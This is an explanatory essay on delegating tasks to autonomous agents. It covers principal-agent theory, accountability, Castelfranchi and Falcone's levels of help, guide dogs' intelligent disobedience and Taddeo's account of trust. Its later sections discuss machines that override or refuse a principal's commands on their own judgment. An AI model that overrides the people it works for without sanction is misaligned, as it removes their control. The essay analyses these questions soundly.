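# Delegating tasks to autonomous agents: trust and accountability without constant supervision

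## Delegation, agents, trust and accountability: the basic ideas

Delegation means handing a task to someone else and relying on the result. Households, firms, armies and governments all depend on it. Economists study it as the principal–agent problem, political scientists as the chain from voters to officials, and philosophers as a question about trust, while computer scientists use it to define a software agent.

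Suppose an owner goes abroad for three weeks and asks a student to look after her house and water the plants. She is the principal, the person or organisation that hands a task to another and relies on the result. The student is the agent, who carries out the task for the principal. An agent can also be a dog, a robot or a program. A task is an action together with the result it should bring about, in this case watering the plants to keep them alive. This is delegation because the owner has made the student's actions part of her own plan and now depends on him for the result.

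The owner leaves the student a page of house-sitting instructions, but it does not cover a heatwave, a boiler that starts to drip, or a man at the door who wants to see the gutters. The student has to make those decisions himself, and together they make up his discretion. Open delegation fixes the result but leaves some or all of the means to the agent, and nearly all house-sitting works this way. Supervision means checking on the agent's work and stepping in to correct it. The owner is abroad, so the only supervision she can manage is a phone call on Sundays.

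The philosopher Annette Baier starts *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) from a similar problem, that of being unable to guard her stamp collection at all times or take her rubber tree on her travels. She argues that nobody can create or maintain most of what they value alone, including their health, children and reputation. They need other people to help look after these things, which also puts those people in a position to harm them.

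### Two senses of "agent"

An agent can be one who acts on its own initiative or one who acts for somebody else. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed some ten definitions that researchers had given of software agents and traced them all to one or both of these uses. They reasoned that acting for another requires being able to act at all, so they set out to define that more basic ability. Their autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat meets this definition, as they admit, but a payroll program does not, because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it runs once and then stops until it is called again.

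The payroll program also shows that their inference proves little. It pays the staff in the employer's place, so in one valid sense it acts for someone, yet it is not an agent by their definition. Acting for another therefore requires doing something, but not having an agenda of one's own.

In delegation, an agent is mainly someone who acts for another. The student is the owner's agent because he looks after the house for her; someone who watered her plants for his own reasons would not be. *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) also starts from this sense, and bases it on the notions of "task" and "on behalf of". But any task that is at all difficult also requires initiative, since an agent without it could not deal with a problem such as a dripping boiler. People with initiative usually have purposes of their own, and the student may want to have friends round.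 The adjective "agentic" is also used in both senses. The psychologist Stanley Milgram used it for people who see themselves as the instrument of someone else's wishes, and so as no longer responsible, whereas writers on AI mostly use it for the capacity to get things done unprompted.

### Tools, regularities and delegation

The owner has other ways to get her garden watered. She could use a tool, such as a sprinkler with a timer. She would then make every decision herself before she leaves, and if the plants drowned, either her setting was wrong or a valve broke. Or she could travel in a wet April and count on the rain, which is relying on a regularity.

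People can also rely on another person's regular habits. Baier gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his punctual habits as a clock. She points out that if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down. The case borders on delegation because they had built his habits into their plans, but he had not taken on a task and had no decisions to make for them. The student has both a task and decisions to make. How much he has to decide can vary, so *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, by Falcone and Castelfranchi, ties levels of delegation to levels of autonomy.

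Trust involves more than dependability. In her lectures *Trust*, Baier (1991) imagines a man whose bank has a standing order to send the same flowers every birthday. The flowers will certainly come, but it would be ironic at best to say that one trusts him to remember, because he has arranged things so that he never has to use his judgement again.

### Why delegation needs trust and accountability

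The central argument has five steps.

1. A principal delegates because she lacks the time, the skill, the knowledge or the presence to do the task herself.
2. The task therefore needs the agent's judgement.
3. Full supervision would cost her what she hoped to save by delegating, or is impossible.
4. The agent's errors, and the agent's own aims, can therefore harm her.
5. So she needs grounds to trust the agent beforehand and someone to answer for the result afterwards.

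The opening claim, that principals delegate to save themselves something, is empirical and not always true. A joiner may let an apprentice cut a joint that the joiner could have cut faster, and watch every stroke. This is delegation, but little can go wrong unseen, so the rest of the argument applies only to cases where the opening claim is true.

Delegated tasks need the agent's judgement partly for a conceptual reason. According to *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, a principal who wants to use the agent's local knowledge cannot specify the task fully; instructions that settled every detail would leave that knowledge unused. For simple errands, the claim rests on experience instead. A reader for the journal that published Baier's article objected that a child sent to post a letter at the corner has no discretion at all. Baier answered that mailboxes stay closed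 in Washington on Inauguration Day and in parts of Manhattan after dark, and that one then trusts the child to bring the letter home and not leave it on the ledge. The objection might hold if such obstacles never arose. An agent can also take too much discretion. A helpful agent often has to go beyond the literal request, but Baier's babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has failed as a babysitter however good the intention.

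On the cost of supervision the standard source is Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent for some service and delegates some decision-making authority in doing so, and they add up what the arrangement costs:

$$\text{agency costs} = \text{monitoring} + \text{bonding} + \text{residual loss}$$

Monitoring is what the principal spends to keep the agent in line. Jensen and Meckling include budgets, pay schemes and operating rules, so the term is wider than supervision. Bonding is what the agent spends on giving guarantees, such as a deposit against breakages. The residual loss is the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would have served the principal best. The owner could pay a neighbour to look in every day, but at some point another visit costs more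 than the damage it would probably prevent, and a sensible owner stops there and accepts the remaining losses. Jensen and Meckling hold that it is "generally impossible" to ensure the best decisions at zero cost.

This is an empirical claim, and technology can change the numbers. A camera in the hall makes it easy to see who comes in, but it doesn't help an owner who doesn't understand boilers. She could watch the plumber all afternoon and still not know whether the valve was right. If she delegated because she lacked knowledge, she also lacks the knowledge she would need to supervise. She can hire a second plumber to check the first, but then she is delegating the supervision too.

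When nobody checks an agent's decisions, a bad one can go through. How often this happens is an empirical question. Jensen and Meckling expect trouble because they assume that both parties pursue their own interests. They quote Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that directors who manage other people's money will not watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners watching their own. Baier adds that a surgeon or plumber who has been careless, or worse, can pass the outcome off as an honest judgement that turned out badly, a point the economics tends to leave out. The discretion that makes the agent useful also lets the agent hide such failures, so the principal may continue to trust the agent and be harmed as a result.

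The conclusion is practical advice, and it holds only for principals who want to avoid risk. Its two halves guard against different failures, and good selection does not make up for weak accountability. The political scientist Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, treats parliamentary government as a series of delegations and judges it well suited to dealing with adverse selection (picking the wrong agent), but less certain to prevent moral hazard (the agent shirking or departing from the principal's wishes once in office).

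On Baier's view, trust is compatible with accountability. Trust is reliance in which the principal forgoes some supervision because of what she believes about the agent. Philosophers dispute what else separates it from mere reliance. Baier requires a belief in the other's good will, and she treats trust as an alternative to vigilance and the threat of sanctions. If the student behaves only because he dreads the owner's return, the owner relies on him without trusting him. But to trust, Baier writes, is "to delay the accounting for a while", so the owner can trust the student for three weeks and then inspect the garden.

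### What accountability is

People often use "accountability" as little more than praise. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people admire in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can call officials to account. Only the mechanism helps with delegation. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever hears the account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

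Some scholars consider reporting and debate sufficient for accountability, but Bovens argues that the actor must also be able to face consequences, even if none are imposed, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because a forum may also reward the actor, and because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be very effective in getting redress. Consequences can also be informal. For the student, they might be a cool goodbye and no second invitation.

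The forum is often the principal, but it can also be a court or professional association judging people who never worked for it. Supervision happens while the work is going on and lets the principal correct it. Accountability comes afterwards, although an agent who expects to give an account may well behave differently from the start. Openness is not enough for accountability, because even with a month of recordings from the hall camera, nobody is held to account unless someone watches them and asks questions.

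Causing a result is different from being accountable for it. If frost bursts a pipe, the student still has to explain whether he left the heating on. A neighbour's cat may cause damage by killing a fern, but it is not accountable to anyone. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a formulation by Olsen in which holding someone to account includes establishing causes, but the forum must also apply standards to the conduct and to the reasons given for it. Legal liability also differs from accountability. Answering to a court is only one of at least five types of accountability in Bovens's list, along with political, administrative, professional and social accountability, and a person can owe money without anyone examining their conduct, as an insurer does after a flood.

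In an organisation, the actor may be hard to identify. So many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can then hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member at random, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Bovens finds the last option the most morally adequate, but it requires working out what each person contributed. A dog or a machine may cause a result but cannot justify it, so some person or firm has to explain it instead.

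### Aristotle's tools and Hobbes's actors

People have long wanted agents to act for them and worried about who is bound by what those agents do. In the *Politics*, Aristotle divides instruments into lifeless ones, such as a ship's rudder, and living ones, such as the look-out man. He then imagines that every instrument could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the legendary statues of Daedalus. If the shuttle could weave and the plectrum play the lyre without a hand to guide them, chief workmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. The remark is part of his account of slavery, which he goes on to defend. The word "anticipating" matters here because a shuttle that anticipated its user's will would be using discretion as well as obeying. The passage does not consider what should happen when the shuttle weaves badly. A few pages later, Aristotle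 mentions masters who save time by leaving the household to a steward so that they can do philosophy or politics.

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Thomas Hobbes considered what happens when agents commit their principals. He took his terms from the theatre. The actor speaks and acts for another, the author owns those words and actions, and authority is the right to act that the author has given. An agreement the actor makes with authority binds the author as if he had made it himself, as far as the commission goes "but no farther". Suppose the student orders a new boiler in the owner's name. If his commission covered this, she must pay. If it did not, the plumber who never asked about his authority took that risk himself. If the student only pretended to have authority, the bargain binds the student alone.

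This works well when the commission lists what the agent may do. Open delegation names a result and leaves the means unstated, and Hobbes gives no rule for deciding what such a commission covers. He does allow for a surety, someone other than the agent who undertakes to perform if the agent fails to. He also holds that a person can represent a bridge or a hospital, but that neither can be an author. He was not considering things that act for people, though. In his scheme, Aristotle's shuttle would be an actor, and the weaver who set it going would presumably be responsible for the cloth, including its flaws.

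### Five questions for any delegation

The same questions apply whether the agent is a student, a dog or a program.

1. What did the principal delegate? The answer should name the result as well as the action, because the two can come apart: the student may water daily and still kill the cactus.
2. How much did the principal leave to the agent? Written instructions are a poor guide to this, since the decisions that matter are often the ones nobody foresaw.
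3. What supervision remained? A Sunday phone call counts only if the owner could learn something from it and do something about it.
4. What did the trust rest on? It might be the student's record, his evident good will or a friend's recommendation. If it was really the deposit, the owner had security and hardly needed trust.
5. Who answered for the result? This means finding out who had to explain, to whom, and what they stood to lose.

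## Agents defined by delegation: the theory of Castelfranchi and Falcone

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two Italian researchers on artificial agents, tried to work out what it takes to act for someone else. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, they argued that the notion of "agent" must be based on a theory of delegation because it relies on the notions of "task" and "on behalf of". They wanted the theory to apply to people as well as programs, and to account for levels of autonomy and for cooperation, in which one party hands over a goal and another takes it up.

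### Tasks, delegation and adoption

Falcone and Castelfranchi define a task as the pair $\tau = (\alpha, g)$ of an action and its intended result. They join the two because nobody can delegate one without the other. People who ask for an action want it to achieve something, and any result they ask for has to come from some action, even if they don't know which.

They write $\text{Delegates}(A\ B\ \tau)$ when a principal A includes B's performance of the task $\tau$ in her plan, and $\text{Adopts}(B\ A\ \tau)$ when B takes on the task for A. An agent who adopts A's goal has it because A has it, and only for as long as she does. Suppose the owner from the last section calls to say she has sold the house and no longer cares about the garden. A student who had adopted her goal would stop watering, while one who waters because he likes tomatoes would continue.

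Both formulas describe states of mind, so either can hold without the other. A can include B's action in her plan without telling him, and B can serve a need of A's that she has no plan for, as when a neighbour takes in a parcel unasked.

### Weak and strict delegation

In weak delegation, A exploits something that B would do anyway. Say the owner's neighbour shovels the whole pavement whenever it snows, including the stretch outside her house, and she therefore leaves snow off the student's list. Falcone and Castelfranchi give these conditions:

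- (a) A wants the task done.
- (b) A believes that another agent, B, has the power to do it.
- (c) A believes that B will do it in time and, if B has a mind, that B intends to.
- (d) A prefers to get it done through B.
- (e) A makes it her goal to get it done through B.
- (f) A makes it her goal not to do it herself, given that she expects B to.

Castelfranchi and Falcone call conditions (a) to (d) the potential for relying on B, and equate this potential with A's trust. Conditions (e) and (f) make up the decision to rely on B. The owner could trust the neighbour in this sense and still pay a contractor in an icy week. This notion of trust differs from the one in the last section because it does not require good will or less supervision. An owner who filmed the neighbour all winter could still meet every condition. Castelfranchi and Falcone discuss checking separately and call it control.

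Castelfranchi later helped to put weak delegation into formal logic. Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007), in *Delegation and mental states*, distinguish passive delegation, which exploits B's action, from active delegation, which brings it about. In both, A wants B to produce a result and does not believe that she has it already. They differ in what A believes would happen without her. Let $N$ stand for "B will produce the result whatever A does". Then

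$$\text{passive: } \neg\,\text{Bel}_A\,\neg N \qquad\qquad \text{active: } \text{Bel}_A\,\neg N$$

A passive delegator thinks it at least possible that B will act without her intervention, whereas an active one believes that B will not. An active delegator must also not expect the result to come about without B. On their definition, people intend a result only if they believe that it needs their own intervention, which is why nobody can intend the sunrise. They prove that a passive delegator does not intend B's action and that an active one does. The owner does not intend the shovelling, because she is only waiting for it to happen, but she does intend the student's watering, because he would not come unless she asked him.

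Strict delegation is based on an agreement. B must believe that he can do the task and that A wants it done, commit himself to A, and intend to do it for her. A and B must also mutually believe all this, meaning that each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. The student and the owner reached such an agreement when he took the keys. A's strict delegation requires B's strict adoption, and Falcone and Castelfranchi call the two together a contract.

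### Open and closed delegation

In closed delegation, the opposite of open delegation, the principal specifies the task completely and expects B only to execute it. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe openness about whether to act at all, as well as openness about the means. "Water the tomatoes if the soil is dry to a finger's depth" fixes the condition, though the student still has to test the soil. "Water them if they need it" also leaves him to decide what the condition is. Either kind of openness gives B work other than execution, such as searching for a plan or choosing between two that would both work.

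Falcone and Castelfranchi say delegation needs to be open partly because the principal doesn't know how the world will change, which is the point about local knowledge from the last section. They also hold that delegating to any autonomous agent involves some openness, since the agent has to monitor and adapt its actions as it performs them. This is true, but it shows only that there is always some openness. Even a student who shifts his grip on a full watering can has discretion in this sense. Whether that openness is significant depends on the facts of each case.

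When delegation is open and covers only part of the principal's plan, she and the agent together carry out a plan that neither of them knows in full. The student got the boiler mended without knowing why she wants the house in good order by May, and she does not know how he did it.

The principal also has to decide who checks the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi use "control" to mean finding out whether the action took place and had its result, which is narrower than supervision because it leaves out stepping in. A can do the checking herself, give it to B or a third party, or go without it. B becomes more autonomous as A specifies the task less, gives up checks or hands them to B, and leaves B more decisions to make. A need not grant the same degree of autonomy in each of these respects, so she may trust the student to choose a plumber and still want to see the bill.

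### Levels of help

A capable agent may see that the principal has asked for the wrong thing, so the theory also sorts B's help into levels by how far it departs from A's request. The table illustrates these levels with a student whom the owner has asked to water the tomatoes every evening.

| Level | What the agent does | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-help | Less than the principal asked | Waters every third evening |
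| Literal help | Exactly what she asked | Waters every evening |
| Over-help | More, within her plan | Also ties up the stems |
| Critical help | Gets her result by a different action | Waters in the morning, to avoid mildew |
| Critical over-help | More than her result, by a different action | Waters in the morning and ties up the stems |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest she had not considered, at the expense of the task | Finds blight and pulls up the tomatoes to save the potatoes |

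A more intelligent agent is more likely to depart from the request and give the principal something she did not expect. Falcone and Castelfranchi nevertheless think that most of the resulting conflicts end quickly, because the agent means well and the principal has usually "entitled" it to take such initiative. This means that both know she has committed herself not to oppose the initiative or be astonished by it.

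Some conflicts are harder to settle. The agent may disrupt a plan he knows only part of, for example if the owner has promised the tomatoes to a friend. The owner and the agent may disagree about the facts, for example if she knows that her potatoes resist blight and that he pulled up the plants for nothing. Or she may agree that he was right but object that it was not his place to decide. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect this last kind of conflict to matter most in organisations.

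All of these conflicts involve an agent who is trying to help. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* explicitly excludes conflicts that arise from the helper's personal interest. The theory therefore explains a good deal about the student who pulls up the tomatoes, but it doesn't cover the student who sells them, who is the kind of agent that worried Jensen and Meckling.

### A guide dog that refuses to go forward

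A blind woman stands at a kerb with her guide dog. She hears the traffic beside her start to move in the direction she wants to go, and says "forward". The dog stays where it is because a car is turning across their path. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, a term that comes from The Seeing Eye, the oldest guide dog school in the United States. *Cocreating guide dog partnerships* (Pemberton, 2019) describes the school's methods in the 1930s.

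A guide dog and its handler divide the work of crossing a street. According to The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs*, the handler listens to the flow of traffic and chooses when to cross, while the dog watches for cars that turn on red or run the lights. In *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a lecture for handlers at another school, Pilot Dogs, the handler is responsible for judging whether it is safe to step out, and the dog for evading any car that threatens them during the crossing.

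In the theory's terms, the handler is A, the dog is B, and the task consists of an action, crossing, and a result, both reaching the far kerb unhurt. Pemberton reports that Jack Humphrey, The Seeing Eye's head trainer, taught his instructors to give commands in a tone that the dog would feel as a request to comply if it was safe. The handler therefore delegates something closer to "cross if it is safe", and the dog decides whether it is. On that reading, the dog disobeys the word "forward" but carries out the task as delegated, so its refusal is literal help. Judged by the word alone, the refusal would look like hyper-critical help, because the dog does not take the handler across and protects an interest that her command seems to have overlooked.

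Guide dogs also give critical help. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* describes an obstacle that seems to block the whole pavement. The handler orders a turn towards the street to walk round it, but the dog finds a gap and gets past without entering the street. The school accepts this as initiative. The same lecture generally rules out right-angled turns without a command, because the handler needs to keep her orientation. This is the coordination problem that Falcone and Castelfranchi describe, since the handler is navigating and a helpful turn could leave her lost.

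#### How trainers hand over the decision

Trainers can't explain a conditional order to a dog, so they teach it in stages. In Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*, the trainer Pat Miller writes that they first teach the dog to move forward reliably on cue. They then introduce a barrier or a ditch, give the cue, and reward the dog before it takes a step. The trainer touches the obstacle so that the dog connects the reward with standing still, then encourages it to find a way round. Trainers introduce narrow gaps and traffic later. Some decades ago, trainers rapped obstacles with a cane and walked dogs into moving cars, and many dogs dropped out. The Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) gives the example of a silent electric scooter that passes just as the handler says "forward"; trainers praise the dog for waiting.

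Humphrey also trained his instructors, who spent their first month blindfolded day and night. Afterwards they could see, but they still had to stumble if a dog led them over a kerb without stopping. An instructor who avoided the stumble would have taught the dog that somebody else was watching for kerbs.

It is less clear whether the dog adopts the handler's goal, because dogs have reasons of their own to avoid cars. Low branches are better evidence, since a dog could walk under one that would hit its handler in the face. Miller points out that the dog has to judge such obstacles from the human's perspective. It then protects an interest that is not its own, but it may do so for her sake or because stopping there has earned it treats, and the behaviour would look much the same. Strict delegation is ruled out either way, because it requires the dog to believe that the handler believes it can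 do the job. The case is therefore active delegation without a contract, in which the handler gives the word because she believes the dog will not take her across without it.

Engineers who want machines to refuse orders in this way have had to spell out what the dog seems to do at a glance. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sets out five steps from earlier work with Peter Stone. The machine holds standing goals such as the handler's safety, interprets the current command, infers the plan behind it, checks that plan against the goals, and then proposes an alternative, asks, or overrides. A dog at the kerb can probably skip inferring the plan, since an oncoming car is a reason to stay put wherever the handler is going. Mirsky's guide robot could not skip it, because the next turn might be safe but lead towards a crossing the handler cannot manage. If the robot realised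 this and suggested another way, it would be giving critical help.

Two papers address narrower versions of the problem. *R-HTN* (2026) gives planning software directives that override a user's command, and has it look for another way to serve the user's intent, much as a guide dog waits and then crosses. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models a leader and a better-informed follower, and shows that the follower's best strategy keeps the leader from harm and reaches the goal whenever a safe path exists. The model assumes that safe actions stay safe, which is not true on a street.

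#### What the handler still checks, and who answers

Falcone and Castelfranchi expect a principal to trust an agent in some respects and not in others. Guide dog handlers, for example, rely on the dog to notice a nearby car but not to judge the traffic at a junction. Pilot Dogs warns them that it would be unreasonable to expect a dog to assess traffic flow accurately.

Handlers also test the dog, preferably once on every walk. The handler waits at a quiet side road until she hears a car coming on the near side, says "forward" just before the car pulls in front of them, and praises the dog for not moving. If the dog starts to move, she checks it with the harness handle. If it becomes so wary that it won't leave the kerb, she stops the exercise for a few days. She must never try this with traffic on the far side, because she would have to step into the road to do it.

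Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, argue that principal and agent can each increase or reduce the agent's autonomy. They trace the principal's adjustments to a crisis of trust and the agent's to a disagreement about how much trust it has received. A principal can also reduce an agent's autonomy unintentionally. Pilot Dogs warns that if a guide dog's handler habitually steps off the kerb as she says "forward", the dog will assume that it is no longer responsible for safety and will learn to go at once. The handler may not realise that she has taken back the decision until a car comes.

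Her trust rests on the training, on these rehearsals and on the dog's record with her. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017) interviewed 63 guide dog owners for *She's a dog at the end of the day* and found that safe behaviour in traffic was the most important good quality in a dog. But Pilot Dogs states that no one can guarantee a correct response. If the dog fails, the school can retrain it, and in the 1930s The Seeing Eye required new owners to send in monthly reports. The handler nevertheless remains responsible for the decision to step out. The formulas for delegation and adoption contain no terms for trust, the risk of failure, follow-up by the school or the handler's responsibility.

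### Wolves, watchmen and acting for another

Franklin and Graesser count a wolf hunting an elk as an agent, and also a woman who takes a walk because the sun is out, since each pursues its own agenda. Neither acts on anyone else's behalf, so neither would be an agent if being one meant having a delegated task.

The 1998 claim still holds despite this, because it concerned one notion of "agent" among several. A stronger claim, that all agency comes from delegation, would fail even without the wolf. A principal needs goals and plans before she can delegate anything, so she must already be an agent. If her agency also had to come from a principal, that principal would need another, and so on, so delegation could never begin. The formula $\text{Delegates}(A\ B\ \tau)$ presupposes that A and B are agents, so the theory needs something like Franklin and Graesser's definition as its basis.

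For software, the two definitions are closer than they look, because Franklin and Graesser count goals that somebody else designed into a program as the program's own agenda. A mail filter, for example, has the agenda of sorting mail because its user wants the mail sorted.

A different problem with weak delegation is that its definition is too broad. A burglar might plan to enter a warehouse at ten past two because the night watchman goes home at two. The burglar wants the watchman gone, believes that the watchman can leave, intends to and will, prefers to have the way cleared like this, and has decided to count on it. This meets every condition for weak delegation, but the watchman does not go home on the burglar's behalf.

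Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, object that Falcone and Castelfranchi have missed what makes delegation more than reliance. On their account, the principal must tell the agent that she is relying on him and give him a permission that she has the authority to give, as a car owner does when she asks a mechanic to repair her car. In a stronger form, she imposes an obligation, as a company president does when she sends an employee to a press meeting. This account excludes the burglar, who has told the watchman nothing. But Longin and Nguyen also require that the agent lacked the permission, or the obligation, beforehand. If someone asks a friend to bring back a loaf from the baker's, the friend was always free to buy bread and is still free to refuse. Their definition therefore wrongly implies that the person asking has delegated nothing.

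Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, accepts that the agent may be unaware of the arrangement. He calls his notion "more basic and broader" than the institutional one, in which the principal also passes on resources and some responsibility or duty. This is a fair reply as a description of how people plan, since the burglar's plan does depend on the watchman leaving. But it does not make the watchman anyone's agent, because weak delegation is a fact about the delegator, A, alone.

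Adoption is a better test than delegation of whether someone acts on another's behalf. The student waters the plants because the owner wants it done, whereas the watchman would go home whatever the burglar wanted. By this test, the neighbour who takes in a parcel unasked also acts for another, though nobody delegated anything to her. So an agent is defined mostly by adoption, the half of the theory that its name leaves out. Being an agent in this sense is a relation that one can enter and leave. The student is the owner's agent when he waters her plants and nobody's agent when he has friends round, though Franklin and Graesser's definition applies to the second activity.

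### Adding authority and accountability

Adoption does not settle who has to answer for the result. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, start from that question and build delegation out of responsibility instead of beliefs and plans. They write $S_x A$ for "x is responsible for achieving A", and accept the axiom

$$S_x S_y A \rightarrow S_x A$$

If the owner is responsible for the student being responsible for a watered garden, then she is responsible for the watered garden. This rule comes from the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. The logic also implies that the student is responsible, so the agent and the principal are both responsible. Since $S_x A$ implies that A has come about, these formulas cover only tasks that succeed. Another rule would be needed to determine who is responsible if nobody waters the garden.

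Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, have since added authority and accountability to the definition of delegation. Their paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, cites the 1998 paper for the idea that delegation is more than splitting a job into parts. It defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, makes roles, boundaries and intent clear, and establishes trust between the parties. Either party can be a human or an AI system. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe any case of people relying on one another, good or bad, whereas this definition sets a standard for delegating well.

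Parts of the older scheme reappear under new names. Atomic execution, in which the agent follows a strict specification, corresponds to closed delegation. Open-ended delegation lets the agent break an objective into parts and pursue goals it sets itself along the way. Checking may run continuously, at intervals or after particular events, and the parties should agree on it before the work begins.

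The two theories differ on how open delegation should be. Tomašev and colleagues want a principal to keep dividing work until someone can precisely verify the outcome of each piece, and only then to delegate it. Falcone and Castelfranchi's argument from ignorance gives reason to think this will sometimes be impossible, because the principal cannot divide in advance work that depends on conditions she does not yet know. A handler, for example, could not break a crossing into steps and check each one before the next car arrived.

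Tomašev and colleagues want agents that can object. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that an agent carries out without thinking them over. When instructions pass through several agents, a wide zone lets a small misunderstanding pass down the whole chain. They want agents to recognise a request that breaks no rule but looks doubtful in context, and then challenge it or ask a human.

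Transferring accountability is harder than transferring authority. A handler can give her dog the authority to stop at a kerb, but the dog cannot justify its conduct to anyone, so on a strict reading of the 2026 definition she does not delegate to it. Nor could anyone delegate to a program that has nothing to lose. Tomašev and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They warn that, without a counterpart to the human practice of tying authority to responsibility, nobody will be able to tell who is to blame. It would be simpler to drop the requirement that accountability be transferred, as Norman and Reed's axiom suggests, and to require the principal to decide who will be accountable before she hands over the task.

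## Trust as supervision given up: Taddeo's account and a way to measure it

If an owner leaves her garden to a student, the formula for delegation is the same whether she phones him every hour or doesn't think about the garden again until May. In *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), Taddeo treats trust as the difference between such cases.

Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher, works out her account for programs that trade with one another. She chose programs because their designers set the criteria by which they decide, or the rules by which they learn those criteria, so nobody has to guess at feelings or motives. A buying program A needs some goods g, and a selling program B offers them. The purchase, $P(A, B, g)$, can go ahead without trust, but then A has to spend time looking into B's reliability and checking its performance. If A trusts B, the same purchase takes less effort.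 Taddeo therefore writes trust as a property of the purchase:

$$T(P(A, B, g))$$

The purchase is a first-order relation because it holds between the two programs. Trust is a second-order property because it belongs to that relation and changes how it proceeds. P can also stand for delegation, negotiation or communication. A principal who delegates a task to an agent she trusts avoids both doing the work and supervising it. In *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, Taddeo describes the distinguishing feature of trust as "delegation without supervision".

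Taddeo argues that trust cannot simply be a relation $T(A, B)$ between two parties, because it would then cover everything B might do. Anyone who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust that seller as a lawyer or an astronaut. This is a good argument against $T(A, B)$, but it does not show that trust is a property of a relation. Baier's three-place analysis, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, also allows A to trust the seller with a purchase but not a legal case. Taddeo's account has the practical advantage of locating trust in how the purchase or delegation is carried out, including the hours the principal spends checking, which are easier to measure than attitudes.

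### Trustworthiness as a track record

The programs in Taddeo's model trust only on evidence. Before A trusts B with a goal, it divides B's successes at similar goals by B's attempts, and compares the result with a threshold:

$$\frac{\text{successes}}{\text{attempts}} > \text{threshold}$$

The designer can fix the threshold, or the programs can work it out from the average record in the system and set it above that average. It must also be high enough that A does better by trusting B than by doing the job itself. Two strangers therefore begin without trust, like Crusoe and Friday, though they can still deal with each other. A doesn't need its own history with B, because it can use ratings left by others, as shoppers do online. The score applies to only one kind of goal, since a program that is good at collecting data on a user's purchases may be bad at keeping those purchases private.

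A success rate is weak evidence, though. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks the brother about the boy's character and upbringing, rather than the probability that the boy will assault her, because he needs a basis for estimating the danger.

The causes of failure also affect what the principal should do next. Suppose two students have each kept the plants alive in nine houses out of ten. One drowned some orchids because he didn't know how to water them, and the other went away for a weekend. Taddeo's ratio is the same for both, but the owner should give the first a page of instructions on orchids and hesitate to give the second her keys. The ratio works best for a program that has done the same job thousands of times in the same conditions.

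Taddeo extends her account to people with the example of two bank customers who let the bank pay their bills without checking on it. The rational customer has read reviews, liked an employee she met, and seen her bills paid on time. The gullible customer picked a bank at random because he would rather take the risk than think about it. To cover both, Taddeo relaxes her definition so that the principal only has to consider the agent trustworthy, on whatever grounds. This still hardly fits the gullible customer, who has not considered whether the bank is trustworthy. If trusting means giving up supervision because of what one believes about the agent, he relies on the bank without trusting it.

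### "Trust and forget"

Taddeo worries that whole societies may treat technology as the gullible customer treats his bank. Checking every run of an algorithm would take so many resources that nobody would use the algorithm, so people who depend on algorithms have to leave them mostly unsupervised. After a while they stop noticing the technology, until something goes badly wrong. Taddeo calls this "trust and forget".

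Her example is COMPAS, software used in the United States to estimate how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend over two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. A ratio of successes to attempts could not have revealed this disparity because it does not show which defendants the errors affected.

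On-screen warnings, such as a message that an algorithm's output may not be objective, might help. Taddeo considers them too piecemeal for the long run because each deals with a particular product. She wants norms that require transparency and meaningful human oversight and define the liability of designers, providers and users.

This is in some tension with Taddeo's definition, under which more oversight means less trust. The tension eases if someone other than the principal does the overseeing. A judge has no time to audit a risk score, but a public body could audit the software once on behalf of all courts. The judge would still avoid most of the supervision and would have a better reason for doing without it.

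### Measuring how much supervision a principal gives up

Taddeo also proposed a formula for the level of trust, y, given the resources x that the principal uses, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$y = (1 - 2x)^3$$

A principal who uses no resources has a trust level of 1. At $x = 0.5$ the level is 0. At $x = 1$ it is −1, which means complete distrust, and she may as well do the job herself. Using a tenth of the resources gives 0.51. The exponent represents the friendliness of the setting and can be any suitable odd number. With an exponent of 5, the same tenth gives only 0.33, because people supervise little in a friendly setting, so any supervision counts more heavily against trust.

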